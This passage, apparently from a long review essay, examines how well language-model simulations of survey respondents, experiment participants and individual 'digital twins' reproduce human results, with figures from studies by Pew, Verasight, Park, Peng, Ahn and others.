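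A researcher can also skip the simulated participants and ask the model to forecast the result directly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, did this for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This was a single experiment, but the gap between the two models is wide enough that results from one generation can't be assumed to hold for another. Chen and colleagues, cited in *The AI interviewer*, reported about 78% accuracy over 276 field experiments from economics, which measure behavior in ordinary life. Experiments on complex social issues were among the harder ones to predict.

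### Rerunning published findings

Another approach is to count how many published findings a simulation reproduces. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024, published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025), Cui, Li and Zhou reran 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. In every experiment, participants read about a situation and responded to it, which suits a language model well.

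The first version of the study, *Can AI replace human subjects?*, used only GPT-4 on 154 experiments, covering 618 main effects and 138 interaction effects. A main effect is a treatment's average effect, and an interaction is a change in that effect depending on another factor, such as when a leaflet persuades bus passengers but not drivers. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports that the rates in the later version were 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions.

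*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication (2024)* describes a similar exercise with 133 published findings about the effects of media. The simulations reproduced 84 of 111 main effects, again 76%, but only 27% of the interactions. Some of those failures may be due to weaknesses in the original studies, because detecting an interaction requires a larger sample than detecting a main effect, and interactions often fail to replicate with human participants too.

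These replication rates are less impressive than they look, because journals mostly publish hypotheses that were confirmed, and a simulator that confirmed every hypothesis would score 100%. Cases where people showed no effect are more informative, and Cui and colleagues' models often produced a statistically significant effect in those cases. The simulated effects were also often larger than the human ones, and the models were less reliable on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

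Simulated participants easily produce statistically significant results, partly because their answers vary so little. Suppose a leaflet raises support by 0.1 on a five-point scale, and a human experiment has 200 people in each group. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1.4, the difference has a standard error of 0.14, so the experiment will usually miss the effect. A simulator that doubles the effect and halves the spread of answers finds a difference of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.07, almost three standard errors from zero. That result would look like a false positive, even though the leaflet works and the human study was too small to show it. Some of the apparent false positives in Cui and colleagues' results may have arisen this way, and only larger human studies could show how many.

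Adding simulated participants makes an overestimated effect more misleading, because it narrows the confidence interval without correcting the estimate. Suppose the predicted effect is twice the true one. Increasing each group from 200 to 20,000 simulated participants cuts the standard error to a tenth but leaves the predicted effect twice as large as the true one, so the confidence interval is very narrow and in the wrong place. Cui and colleagues mention both the narrower intervals and the risk of overestimated effects, and recommend using simulation for pilot tests and quick checks of a hypothesis, followed by studies with human participants.

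### Does every simulator exaggerate?

Hoq and Weninger's own experiment suggests that researchers can't correct simulated effects by dividing them all by the same number. Their human participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 278 people saw the headlines alone, and another 244 saw them with a label from an AI system, such as "Unverified" or "Accurate". The researchers then gave three models the same headlines and labels, along with a persona for each participant, and ran the same statistical analysis on the answers.

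| | Variation in ratings explained by the labels | Extra points for own side's headlines over the other side's | Correlation with human changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | 0.00 | 0.72 |

The last column compares how much the ratings changed in 63 combinations of headline, label and political affiliation. GPT-5.2 and Gemma have almost the same correlation, but Gemma's changes were smaller than the human ones. Llama's correlation is fairly good, but its overall response to the labels was about eight times the human one in standard deviations, and it showed no political favoritism.

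GPT-5.2 is much newer and larger than the other two models, so its close match is encouraging. But this is only one experiment, and the human effect was so small that a model unaffected by the labels would also have come close on the first measure. The correlation of 0.86 is better evidence, because a model could hardly reach it unless the labels changed its answers in roughly the right places.

Simulators can also understate effects. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test on data from Upworthy, a website that showed readers different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. The engineers asked GPT-4o-mini how often a typical user would click on each headline. The differences between its predictions were only 39% as large as the human effect, so halving them would have left less than a fifth of that effect.

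Researchers therefore need human data to estimate the correction for their particular model, prompt and outcome. They can use such data to calibrate the predictions statistically, an approach Hullman and colleagues discuss, or train the model on past experiments, as Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*.

### Realistic answers, inaccurate effects

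Researchers often turn to simulation because they have no human experiment, which leaves them nothing to calibrate the simulation against. Instead, they usually check whether the simulated answers resemble real ones, hoping that a simulator that answers like people will also react to a treatment like people. Li and Ji tested whether this is true.

Their main dataset comes from the international climate experiment, which tested 11 ways of changing people's attitudes against a control group that received no intervention. For example, some participants learned how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and others wrote a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and one actual behavior: completing a task to have up to eight trees planted.

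Li and Ji gave three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) a profile of each participant, including age, education, politics and household appliances, along with the text of any intervention. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions, which had the advantage of learning from human answers, but had about twice the regressions' error on treatment effects. A researcher who checked only the individual answers would have had little reason to suspect this larger error.

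The more troubling result concerns the choice of prompt. Li and Ji tested several prompts on people in the control group, as a researcher would have to do before running the experiment, and selected two. One included the real answers of six similar people from the same country. The other told the model to apply a psychological theory by inferring the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting the answer.

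With the six examples, all three models gave their most realistic individual answers, but the estimated treatment effects became less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome, sometimes much less accurate. For tree planting, Claude's error rose from 8 points to 44 on a 100-point scale. This is more surprising because the examples were real answers from six people in the same experimental condition as the person being simulated. Someone forecasting a new experiment would not have those answers.

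The theory-based prompt, by contrast, predicted treatment effects more accurately in eight of the nine combinations and reduced the average error from about 9 points to between 5.4 and 5.8, but it didn't consistently make individual answers more realistic. Someone who chose a prompt by how realistic its answers were would therefore have chosen the worse one for predicting treatment effects.

Realism was no better a guide to the countries in which a simulation could be trusted. The correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was only 0.10, and for GPT-4o-mini only three countries were among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects. I put less weight on this than on the prompt results because the human effects are themselves uncertain.

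The 59,508 participants were spread over 62 countries and 12 conditions, which leaves only about 80 people per condition in each country. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 4 points, and that noise would weaken any correlation. However, Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two more climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total.

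### How both results can hold

Ashokkumar and colleagues' apparently positive result contradicts Li and Ji's apparently negative one less than it seems. Li and Ji mainly claim that realistic answers are poor evidence of accurate effects. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared predicted effects directly with measured ones, so they didn't rely on realistic answers as evidence.

The two studies also scored the predictions differently. Ashokkumar and colleagues emphasize correlation, which stays the same if every predicted effect is exaggerated by the same factor, while Li and Ji use absolute error, which includes the full exaggeration.

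The tasks also differed in difficulty. The 70 American experiments covered many subjects, so their effects could vary more. Li and Ji's 11 interventions all targeted the same few climate outcomes, which makes their experiment more like the megastudies, where GPT-4's correlations were also lower. Li and Ji also scored each country separately. Much of the error in their study came from tree planting, whereas the American experiments were surveys.

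Li and Ji used small, older models, and they say that larger or newer ones might behave differently. Larger models did better in Zhang and colleagues' operations experiments, so a current model might well have smaller errors on the climate data. It would still need testing on treatment effects, because even a larger model's most realistic prompt may not be its most accurate one.

For now, the evidence supports using simulations to rank text-based treatments by their effect on Americans' survey answers, especially when the treatments differ a lot. There is much less support for using them to estimate the size of an effect, or to predict behavior rather than survey answers.

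### When attitudes and actions come apart

Li and Ji looked more closely at why tree planting was so hard to predict. Among the human participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with the number of trees planted. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt, even though the researchers had asked for beliefs and actions in separate runs. The model seems to have based its predictions of what a person would do partly on what that person would believe.

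They also rewrote three of the interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive content. Reversing the message about scientific consensus reduced the overestimate of its effect on belief by 4.5 points, so the model was at least responding to the argument. The predictions for tree planting didn't move in a consistent direction. Telling the model that behavior changes more slowly and by less than attitudes do reduced the error by 2 points for the consensus message but increased it by 8 for an exercise about one's future self.

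This matters when reward learning relies on people's behavior. Suppose a woman plants one standard deviation fewer trees than average. Based on the human correlation, the best linear estimate of her belief in climate change is 0.11 standard deviations below average. An assistant that interpreted her behavior using GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers would estimate 0.39 below, or 0.75 with the theory-based prompt, and would conclude that she cares much less about the climate than she does.

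## Can simulated samples replace survey respondents?

A constant error cancels out of a treatment effect because the effect is a difference between two conditions. A pollster wants to know how support for the bus charge differs between groups, but also what share of people support it, and the error remains in that share.

Surveys seem easy to simulate with a language model because the questions are short, pollsters have asked many of them for decades, and many of the results are online. Political scientists were among the first to try it.

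### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "silicon sample" in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, a base model from 2020, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. For each real respondent, they wrote a short first-person description with details such as race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics and church attendance. The text ended with a sentence about voting that broke off just before the candidate's name. They took the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two main candidates' names as the simulated vote.

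Argyle and colleagues were looking for what they called *algorithmic fidelity*: how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in different human groups. The thought was that a model doesn't have a single political bias. It has absorbed the views of many kinds of people, and the right persona should bring out the right ones. They proposed four tests:

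- readers can't tell the simulated text from human text;
- readers can work out from the text what sort of person it is supposed to come from;
- the answer follows naturally from the persona;
- across a whole sample, traits, attitudes and behavior go together as they do in human data.

GPT-3 did well. When people judged lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans, they took the simulated lists for human ones about as often as they did the real lists. The simulated votes were also close to what the same respondents had reported:

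| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it can't have memorized the 2020 result, though its largest error was also in 2020. The simulated vote matched the individual respondent's real vote in close to 90% of cases.

That figure is less impressive than it seems, because the persona stated the person's party. Roughly nine in ten Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so a rule predicting that people vote for their own party would be about as accurate. The match was much weaker among independents who leaned towards neither party, to whom that rule doesn't apply. Argyle and colleagues warned that researchers would have to check fidelity again for each model and each topic.

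### Early objections

Others soon asked whose views a model expresses without a persona. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put about 1,500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The gap between the models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained further on human ratings leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. One assigned more than 99% probability to approving of President Biden's performance. Nearly all the models poorly represented some groups, such as people over 65 and widowed people. Personas helped a little, but the same groups remained poorly represented.

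Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) doubted that such answers were opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, they gave dozens of models questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's large annual survey. Many models favored whichever answer was labeled "A". When the researchers shuffled the answer options and averaged over the orderings, much of the apparent difference between models disappeared, and the answers moved closer to an even split across the options.

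A model that answers at random can seem to represent a particular group. Suppose one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 85 to 15. Random answers are 5 points away from the first group and 35 from the second, so the model seems to share the first group's views. This criticism applies mainly to studies that ask a model for its own answers. A persona gives the model information to base its answers on, and the simulated votes were clearly not random. But answer-order effects are easy to check for, and a silicon sample that fails the check is worthless.

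*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) tested personas by having ChatGPT play ANES respondents and rate 11 social and political groups on "feeling thermometers", which run from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the ratings varied too little, and their relationships with personal traits were often wrong. In the regressions that political scientists usually run on such data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from their human counterparts. About a third of those had the opposite sign, so a study of which kinds of people feel warmly towards labor unions, for example, could get the direction of a relationship wrong.

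Small changes in the prompt also shifted the answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results three months later. A pollster would interpret such a shift between two human surveys as a change in opinion, but a silicon sample might have shifted because the company running the model updated it.

### Pew's test

These studies used models that are now several generations old. The best recent evidence comes from the nonprofit Pew Research Center. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) built digital twins from survey participants' profile information. They compared the twins' answers with real answers from three waves of the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom Pew surveys repeatedly. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results were off by 12 percentage points on average, according to the local news story *Pew test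 finds AI survey stand-ins miss public opinion by 12 points* (2026).

An error of 12 points can turn a 56% majority into a 44% minority. For comparison, a truly random sample of 1,000 people would estimate a 50% share with an average error of a little over 1 point. Real polls have larger errors because many people refuse to take part and those who agree are not typical, but on most questions the error should still be well under 12 points.

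Pew's test was also fairly generous, because digital twins start with more information than simpler personas do. But Pew has a stake in the answer, since its work is surveying people. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. The test's design limits how much this stake could affect the result, because it compares the twins' answers with the panel's actual answers.

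*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same study, reports that the simulated respondents erred systematically, exaggerating differences between demographic groups and making some answers look nearly universal. Both errors could come from the narrow range of answers seen in the economic experiments. A simulator that always gives a group's majority answer exaggerates the difference between groups with opposite majorities. When the majorities agree, it hides any difference between the groups and makes their answer look unanimous.

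If an assistant starts from a simulator's estimate of what a group wants, an exaggerated estimate can outweigh an individual's feedback. Suppose 60% of a group want something, but the simulator puts the figure at 95%. A member of the group then gives the assistant feedback that people who don't want it are four times as likely to give as people who do. The probability that she wants it should fall from 60% to 27%. An assistant that starts from 95% lowers it only to 83%, so it keeps treating her as a typical member of her group after she has indicated otherwise.

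Pew found the results especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The finding about Black adults fits an earlier comparison by the survey company Verasight, quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), in which errors on disapproval of Donald Trump reached 15 points among Black respondents, compared with an average of about 8 points for core demographic groups. The finding about Republicans is more surprising, because in Ashokkumar and colleagues' work on survey experiments, predictions of treatment effects were slightly more accurate for Republicans. But the two results don't conflict, since a simulator can be wrong about what Republicans think and still predict fairly well how far a message would move them.

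### A group as outsiders see it

A larger model won't necessarily fix errors about groups, because some of them may come from the way people write. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) argues that people seldom mention their own identity when they write. A blind woman who posts a recipe or complains about her landlord usually doesn't add that she is blind. Text containing the word "blind" is more often about blind people, and sighted people wrote much of it. A persona that begins "You are a blind woman" therefore draws on what others have written about blind women. The recipe and the complaint are better evidence of how she thinks and talks, but they contribute little because nothing in them identifies her as blind.

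One study compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered open-ended questions as members of a demographic group, and others answered the same questions while imagining that they belonged to it. For some identities, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

The models also flattened the groups, so simulated members differed less from one another than real members did. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace this to training that rewards likely text, which favors a group's typical answer over its unusual ones. (Researchers disagree about how much of the lost variation comes from this and how much from later training the model to be an assistant.) Wang and colleagues found two partial remedies. Replacing the persona's identity label with a name that suggests the identity made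 the answers less like an outsider's, and raising the temperature made them more varied.

The four models are old and the questions were open-ended, so the study can't show how much of Pew's error has this cause. But the explanation fits Pew's results. If a label such as "Black" or "Republican" mostly leads a model to draw on writing about race or party, simulated group members should answer as if that one trait determined all their views, and the differences between groups should be too large.

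### Forecasting the 2026 Senate races

Memorized answers can't help a model forecast an election that hasn't happened yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) covers 14 competitive US Senate races, for which the company froze forecasts five weeks before election day.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when silicon samples do badly, but it seems to have made a serious attempt at building one. The researchers started from a table of 21 million combinations of personal traits, with an estimate of how many people have each one. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas per state. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

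They scored both the forecasts and polling averages from the same day against early returns, using root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight.

| | Silicon samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The silicon samples were less accurate than the polls, but not by much. The lean accounts for a good part of the difference. Subtracting each method's average lean from its error leaves about 6 points for the silicon samples and 5 for the polls. The 14 races, all held on one day, also amount to fewer than 14 independent tests, because polls and simulations each tend to miss in the same direction across races. In another election, the silicon samples could plausibly have been more accurate. But the result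 does rule out the claim that a current model with careful personas clearly beats polling.

The study's design may explain the Republican lean. The personas matched the electorate of 2024, when Trump won. If some voters then moved towards the Democrats, the model had to predict which ones, and party membership would not have identified them. The forecasts were least accurate for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose votes are the hardest to infer from party and past behavior. GPT-3's predictions were also less accurate for independents.

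The Senate test and Pew's study found opposite errors in the size of group differences. Verasight's simulated groups differed in the right directions compared with a large survey of voters (a correlation of 0.79), but by too little, whereas Pew's differed by too much. A model that always gives each group's majority answer could produce either error, and the two studies also used different questions and prompts. Researchers using a silicon sample therefore can't tell from the simulation alone whether a gap between old and young voters is too large or too small.

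An 8.3-point error is also much smaller than Pew's average of 12 points, and the gap is wider than it looks because only the first is an error in the margin between candidates. When a candidate gains a point from an opponent, the margin moves by two, so an 8.3-point error in the margin is only about 4 points on a candidate's share of the vote, a third of Pew's average error.

### Familiar questions and new ones

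Elections are close to the best case for this method, as Verasight acknowledges. Party predicts most votes, and the personas include party. Party also predicts presidential approval. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight tried to build the strongest simulation it could and came within about 2 points of the real figure for approval of Trump. On newer questions the error reached 12.8 points. Even where the total was accurate, the figures for party groups were off by 10 to 14 points, so those errors must have largely cancelled out.

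Silicon samples work best on questions that pollsters ask every week, for which real answers are already available, and worst on new issues, where a poll would be most useful. This limits how much money they can save on polling.

Newer models haven't yet solved this. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found no reliable gain from upgrading to GPT-5, and *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* still found failures on political and non-political questions with GPT-5.2 in January 2026. Pew's results from September are similar. All of this evidence comes from two organizations that survey people. It would be useful for a company that sells silicon samples to publish forecasts on new questions before the human answers come in.

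### What silicon samples are good for

Defenders of simulated samples reasonably argue that these comparisons set the wrong standard. Polls also depend on guesses, because pollsters have to weight their samples to make up for the people who didn't answer. This is partly why the Senate polls missed by 6.4 points. When a campaign or a town council has no money for a survey, the alternative to a simulated sample is often somebody's hunch. A rough forecast that costs a few dollars might well be more accurate than the hunch, and it can cover a hundred draft questions where a human survey could test only ten.

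Verasight describes silicon samples as predictions rather than measurements. They can be useful if people treat them that way, but they will reflect whatever the model gets wrong about the public.

Piloting a questionnaire is the most convincing use. Suppose the council has drafted 20 questions about the bus charge. Testing them on 200 personas could reveal that people without cars are asked where they park, or that two questions produce the same answers, so one can be cut. Mistakes at this stage do little harm because real residents will still answer the final version. In *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, Futurism quotes researchers at Northeastern University who recommend a similar division of labor, with AI improving the research design and human samples remaining the standard for the data.

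Even a pilot survey with simulated respondents can mislead. One of a pilot's main purposes is to find questions that people can't answer, but the models in the comparison FlowingData quotes almost never answered "don't know", though about 3% of people did. A model that can give the melting point of aluminum is a poor test of whether residents understand the phrase "congestion-linked fare subsidy".

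Political parties face a similar choice with simulated focus groups. In Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab describes rules he and his colleagues drew up for using them. Under these rules, a party should not use simulated voters to find out how people make sense of politics. It may use them to help choose between messages or positions, depending on how much is at stake and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. For example, a party could use them for internal brainstorming but not to decide whether to enter an alliance with another party.

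Novelli's rules seem about right given the error sizes, but they should also reflect that a silicon sample is more reliable for overall opinion on a familiar partisan question than for a particular group's views or anything new. A party testing a message on simulated young independents is relying on the simulation where the Senate forecasts were worst, even if it uses the results only internally.

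Some organizations have already used language models as survey respondents. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* describes an Axios story that reported how many people trust their doctors and nurses without mentioning that the respondents were language models run by a company called Aaru. The Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a survey of 373 real respondents. Increasing a simple random sample from 373 to 487 people would cut the margin of error from about 5.1 points to 4.4, but in this survey the number of people who had given an opinion was still 373.

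## Can a model simulate one particular person?

A simulator can be useful for polling even if it mispredicts individuals, as long as its errors cancel out over the sample. An assistant that acts for one person has to predict what that person wants. If 60% of travelers prefer the faster train, an assistant with only that figure can do no better than book the faster train for everyone, which is the wrong ticket for 40% of them. Learning a person's preferences therefore takes individual fidelity, the ability to predict how that person's answer to a question differs from the average answer.

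### Agents built from interviews

In the best-known attempt, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults and had an AI interviewer talk with each of them for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written about people's lives and their views on current issues, and it also asked its own follow-up questions. To build a person's digital twin, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

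The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The study's famous figure, 0.85, depends on that repeat. The twins, run on GPT-4o, chose the same GSS answer as their person 68.85% of the time, while the people themselves chose the same answer both times in 81.25% of cases. The figure is the first rate divided by the second, so the twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. It doesn't mean that the twins were right 85% of the time or that they captured 85% of what sets a person apart.

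Giving everyone the most common answer to each question is a better baseline than random guessing, which would match 27% of the answers. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues added this baseline, switched to Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped 27 questions that nearly repeated something from the interview.

| Prediction | Share of GSS answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
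| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

By the original measure, giving everyone the most common answer is already 75% as accurate as the people themselves. Using the interview closes half of the remaining gap, and using the interview and survey answers together closes two thirds. This is the strongest result of its kind and shows that the simulations capture real differences between individuals, though less well than "85%" suggests. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but revised the paper afterwards.

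The twins were less accurate in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, whatever information they had. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Two hours of conversation about someone's life did not help the model predict how that person would divide money, even though the games are the closest this study comes to observing preferences in action.

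### New questions for old acquaintances

Access to the interviews is restricted, so much of the later work uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset by Olivier Toubia and colleagues. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. Toubia's team reported that twins built from these answers reached 72% accuracy on questions left out of the persona, which is 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers.

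Peng, Gui and colleagues gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. The twins, run on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

The researchers scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the real person's answer, where distance is a fraction of the answer scale. Correlation, calculated separately for each outcome, measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

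| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing (empty persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Nearly all of the accuracy was there before the model knew anything about the person. More than 500 answers added 0.014 to the empty persona's score, and they were no significant improvement on the 14 demographic facts. They helped more with the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. (The empty persona's correlation isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

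GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero had the highest correlation, 0.232. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions:

- insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the empty persona's answers than to those of the people they represented;
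- stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer still to those of twins built from demographic facts alone;
- representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views;
- ideological bias: compared with their people, the twins were more inclined to think that others can be trusted, and also more accepting of hiring algorithms;
- hyper-rationality: the twins knew too much and made too few of the usual mistakes.

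The similarity between the two sets of predictions is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it looks. Two sets from the same model will usually be closer to each other than to real answers, because real answers also contain noise and quirks that neither set could predict. The almost equal accuracy with and without the extra 500 answers is better evidence.

The twins were generally hyper-rational, but in a classic experiment they showed a strong tendency to stick with a default option, as people do. They didn't show it in a newly designed experiment, so they had probably learned the published result from the training data.

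Some of these distortions are avoidable. Park and colleagues checked their own twins for the first one. A twin given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with its person 61%. A twin given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with its person 73%. Hyper-rationality in the games, however, did not shrink.

### What an answer is made of

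A correlation of 0.2 could mean that the twins know little about people, or that people answer half at random and nobody could do much better. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these possibilities by splitting each answer into parts. In this invented example, three residents rate their support for two proposals from 0 to 100, and do so again a month later:

| | First answer | Second answer | Item mean | General part | Question-specific part | Noise in first answer |
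|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, bus charge | 80 | 70 | 50 | +5 | +20 | +5 |
| Ana, cycle lanes | 40 | 50 | 60 | +5 | −20 | −5 |
| Ben, bus charge | 40 | 50 | 50 | +5 | −10 | −5 |
| Ben, cycle lanes | 75 | 75 | 60 | +5 | +10 | 0 |
| Cara, bus charge | 30 | 30 | 50 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Cara, cycle lanes | 65 | 55 | 60 | −10 | +10 | +5 |

The last four columns add up to the first answer. Ana's first answer for the bus charge was 80, a deviation of +30 from the item mean of 50. A month later she answered 70, so part of that deviation didn't last. Her two answers average 75, which is 25 above the item mean, so +25 of the deviation is *stable signal* and the other +5 is *noise*.

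The stable signal splits once more. Ana's stable deviations are +25 for the bus charge and −15 for the cycle lanes, and their average is +5. This is the general part, which is the same for every question: Ana tends to give slightly higher answers than other people. What remains, +20 for the bus charge and −20 for the cycle lanes, is the question-specific part. (Averaging two answers leaves some noise in the result, so Ahn and colleagues estimated the size of each part with a statistical model fitted to everyone's answers.)

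The question-specific part matters most for learning preferences. Ana's general part may just be a habit of giving high marks, and adding 5 points to all her ratings doesn't change which proposal she likes better. Her question-specific part is why she prefers the bus charge when the average resident prefers the cycle lanes.

Ahn and colleagues could do this with real data because Twin-2K-500 had asked some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Across 49 of those questions, the variance of people's deviations from the item mean divided up as follows:

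| Part of the deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Question-specific | 54.8% |
| General | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The first two rows add up to 61.2%, the most that any prediction could explain. The twins, run on GPT-4.1-mini, explained 5.3%. So people aren't especially random, and most of what the twins missed was stable.

In a separate calculation, the twins recovered about a third of the general part but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. The person's own earlier answer, which the twins were not given, recovered 58% of the question-specific part. It didn't recover the rest because that answer contains noise too.

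The twins' predictions contained a small amount of real information about the individuals they simulated. In Peng and colleagues' data, they explained 4.4% of the variance in deviations. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned each twin's predictions to another participant in the same study, the predictions never explained more than 0.04% in 10,000 attempts.

### Losing to the average

Ahn and colleagues also compared the models with an *item-mean baseline*, which uses no information about the individual and predicts the average of the other participants' answers to each question. Besides the two twin datasets, the comparison covered GPT-3's answers to four attitude questions from the first silicon samples, and a model that Kolluri and colleagues had trained on social science experiments, tested on 40 studies not in its training data.

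| Dataset | Model's accuracy (of 100) | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline scored higher in all four. It has an advantage, because it uses real people's answers to the question it predicts, and the models had none. If nobody has answered a question yet, there is no item mean to use, and a model's estimate of the mean can be valuable. In the new studies, the models' averages had a correlation of 0.77 with the human averages. Still, the baseline's scores show that a method can score in the seventies without any information about the person.

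The three residents show why. If a simulator predicts 50 for the bus charge and 60 for the cycle lanes for every resident, it is off by 16.7 points on average, an accuracy of 83. The residents' own second answers differ from their first answers by 6.7 points on average, an accuracy of 93. A simulator with no information about Ana, Ben or Cara could therefore be described as reproducing their answers 89% as accurately as they do themselves, even though it gets Ana's preference between the two proposals backwards.

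Much the same happened in Twin-2K-500. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the original test, the twins reached 89.0% of people's own accuracy, while the item-mean baseline reached 92.6%. Toubia's team correctly found that the twins did well on accuracy, and Peng and colleagues correctly found that they did poorly on correlations across people, which predicting the item mean can't raise.

Most studies have not reported this baseline. Of the 52 empirical papers in Ahn and colleagues' review that proposed using simulated participants, six compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions, and none of those six reported the item-mean baseline. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality tests, where low average error often came from predictions close to what the model would predict for people in general.

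It may seem odd that a twin with some knowledge of the person can do worse than a predictor with none. Suppose a twin has every item mean exactly right. Let *k* be the spread of its predicted deviations as a fraction of the human spread, and *r* their correlation with the real deviations. Its mean squared error, in units of the human variance, is:

1 + k² − 2rk

Predicting the item mean makes *k* zero and the error 1, so a twin does better only if *r* is more than half of *k*. For GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero, *k* was typically about 0.63 and *r* about 0.23, which gives an error of 1.10. The twins' predictions were too far from the item mean for such a low *r*. Shrinking each predicted deviation to a bit over a third of its size would lower the error to 0.95, slightly better than predicting the item mean.

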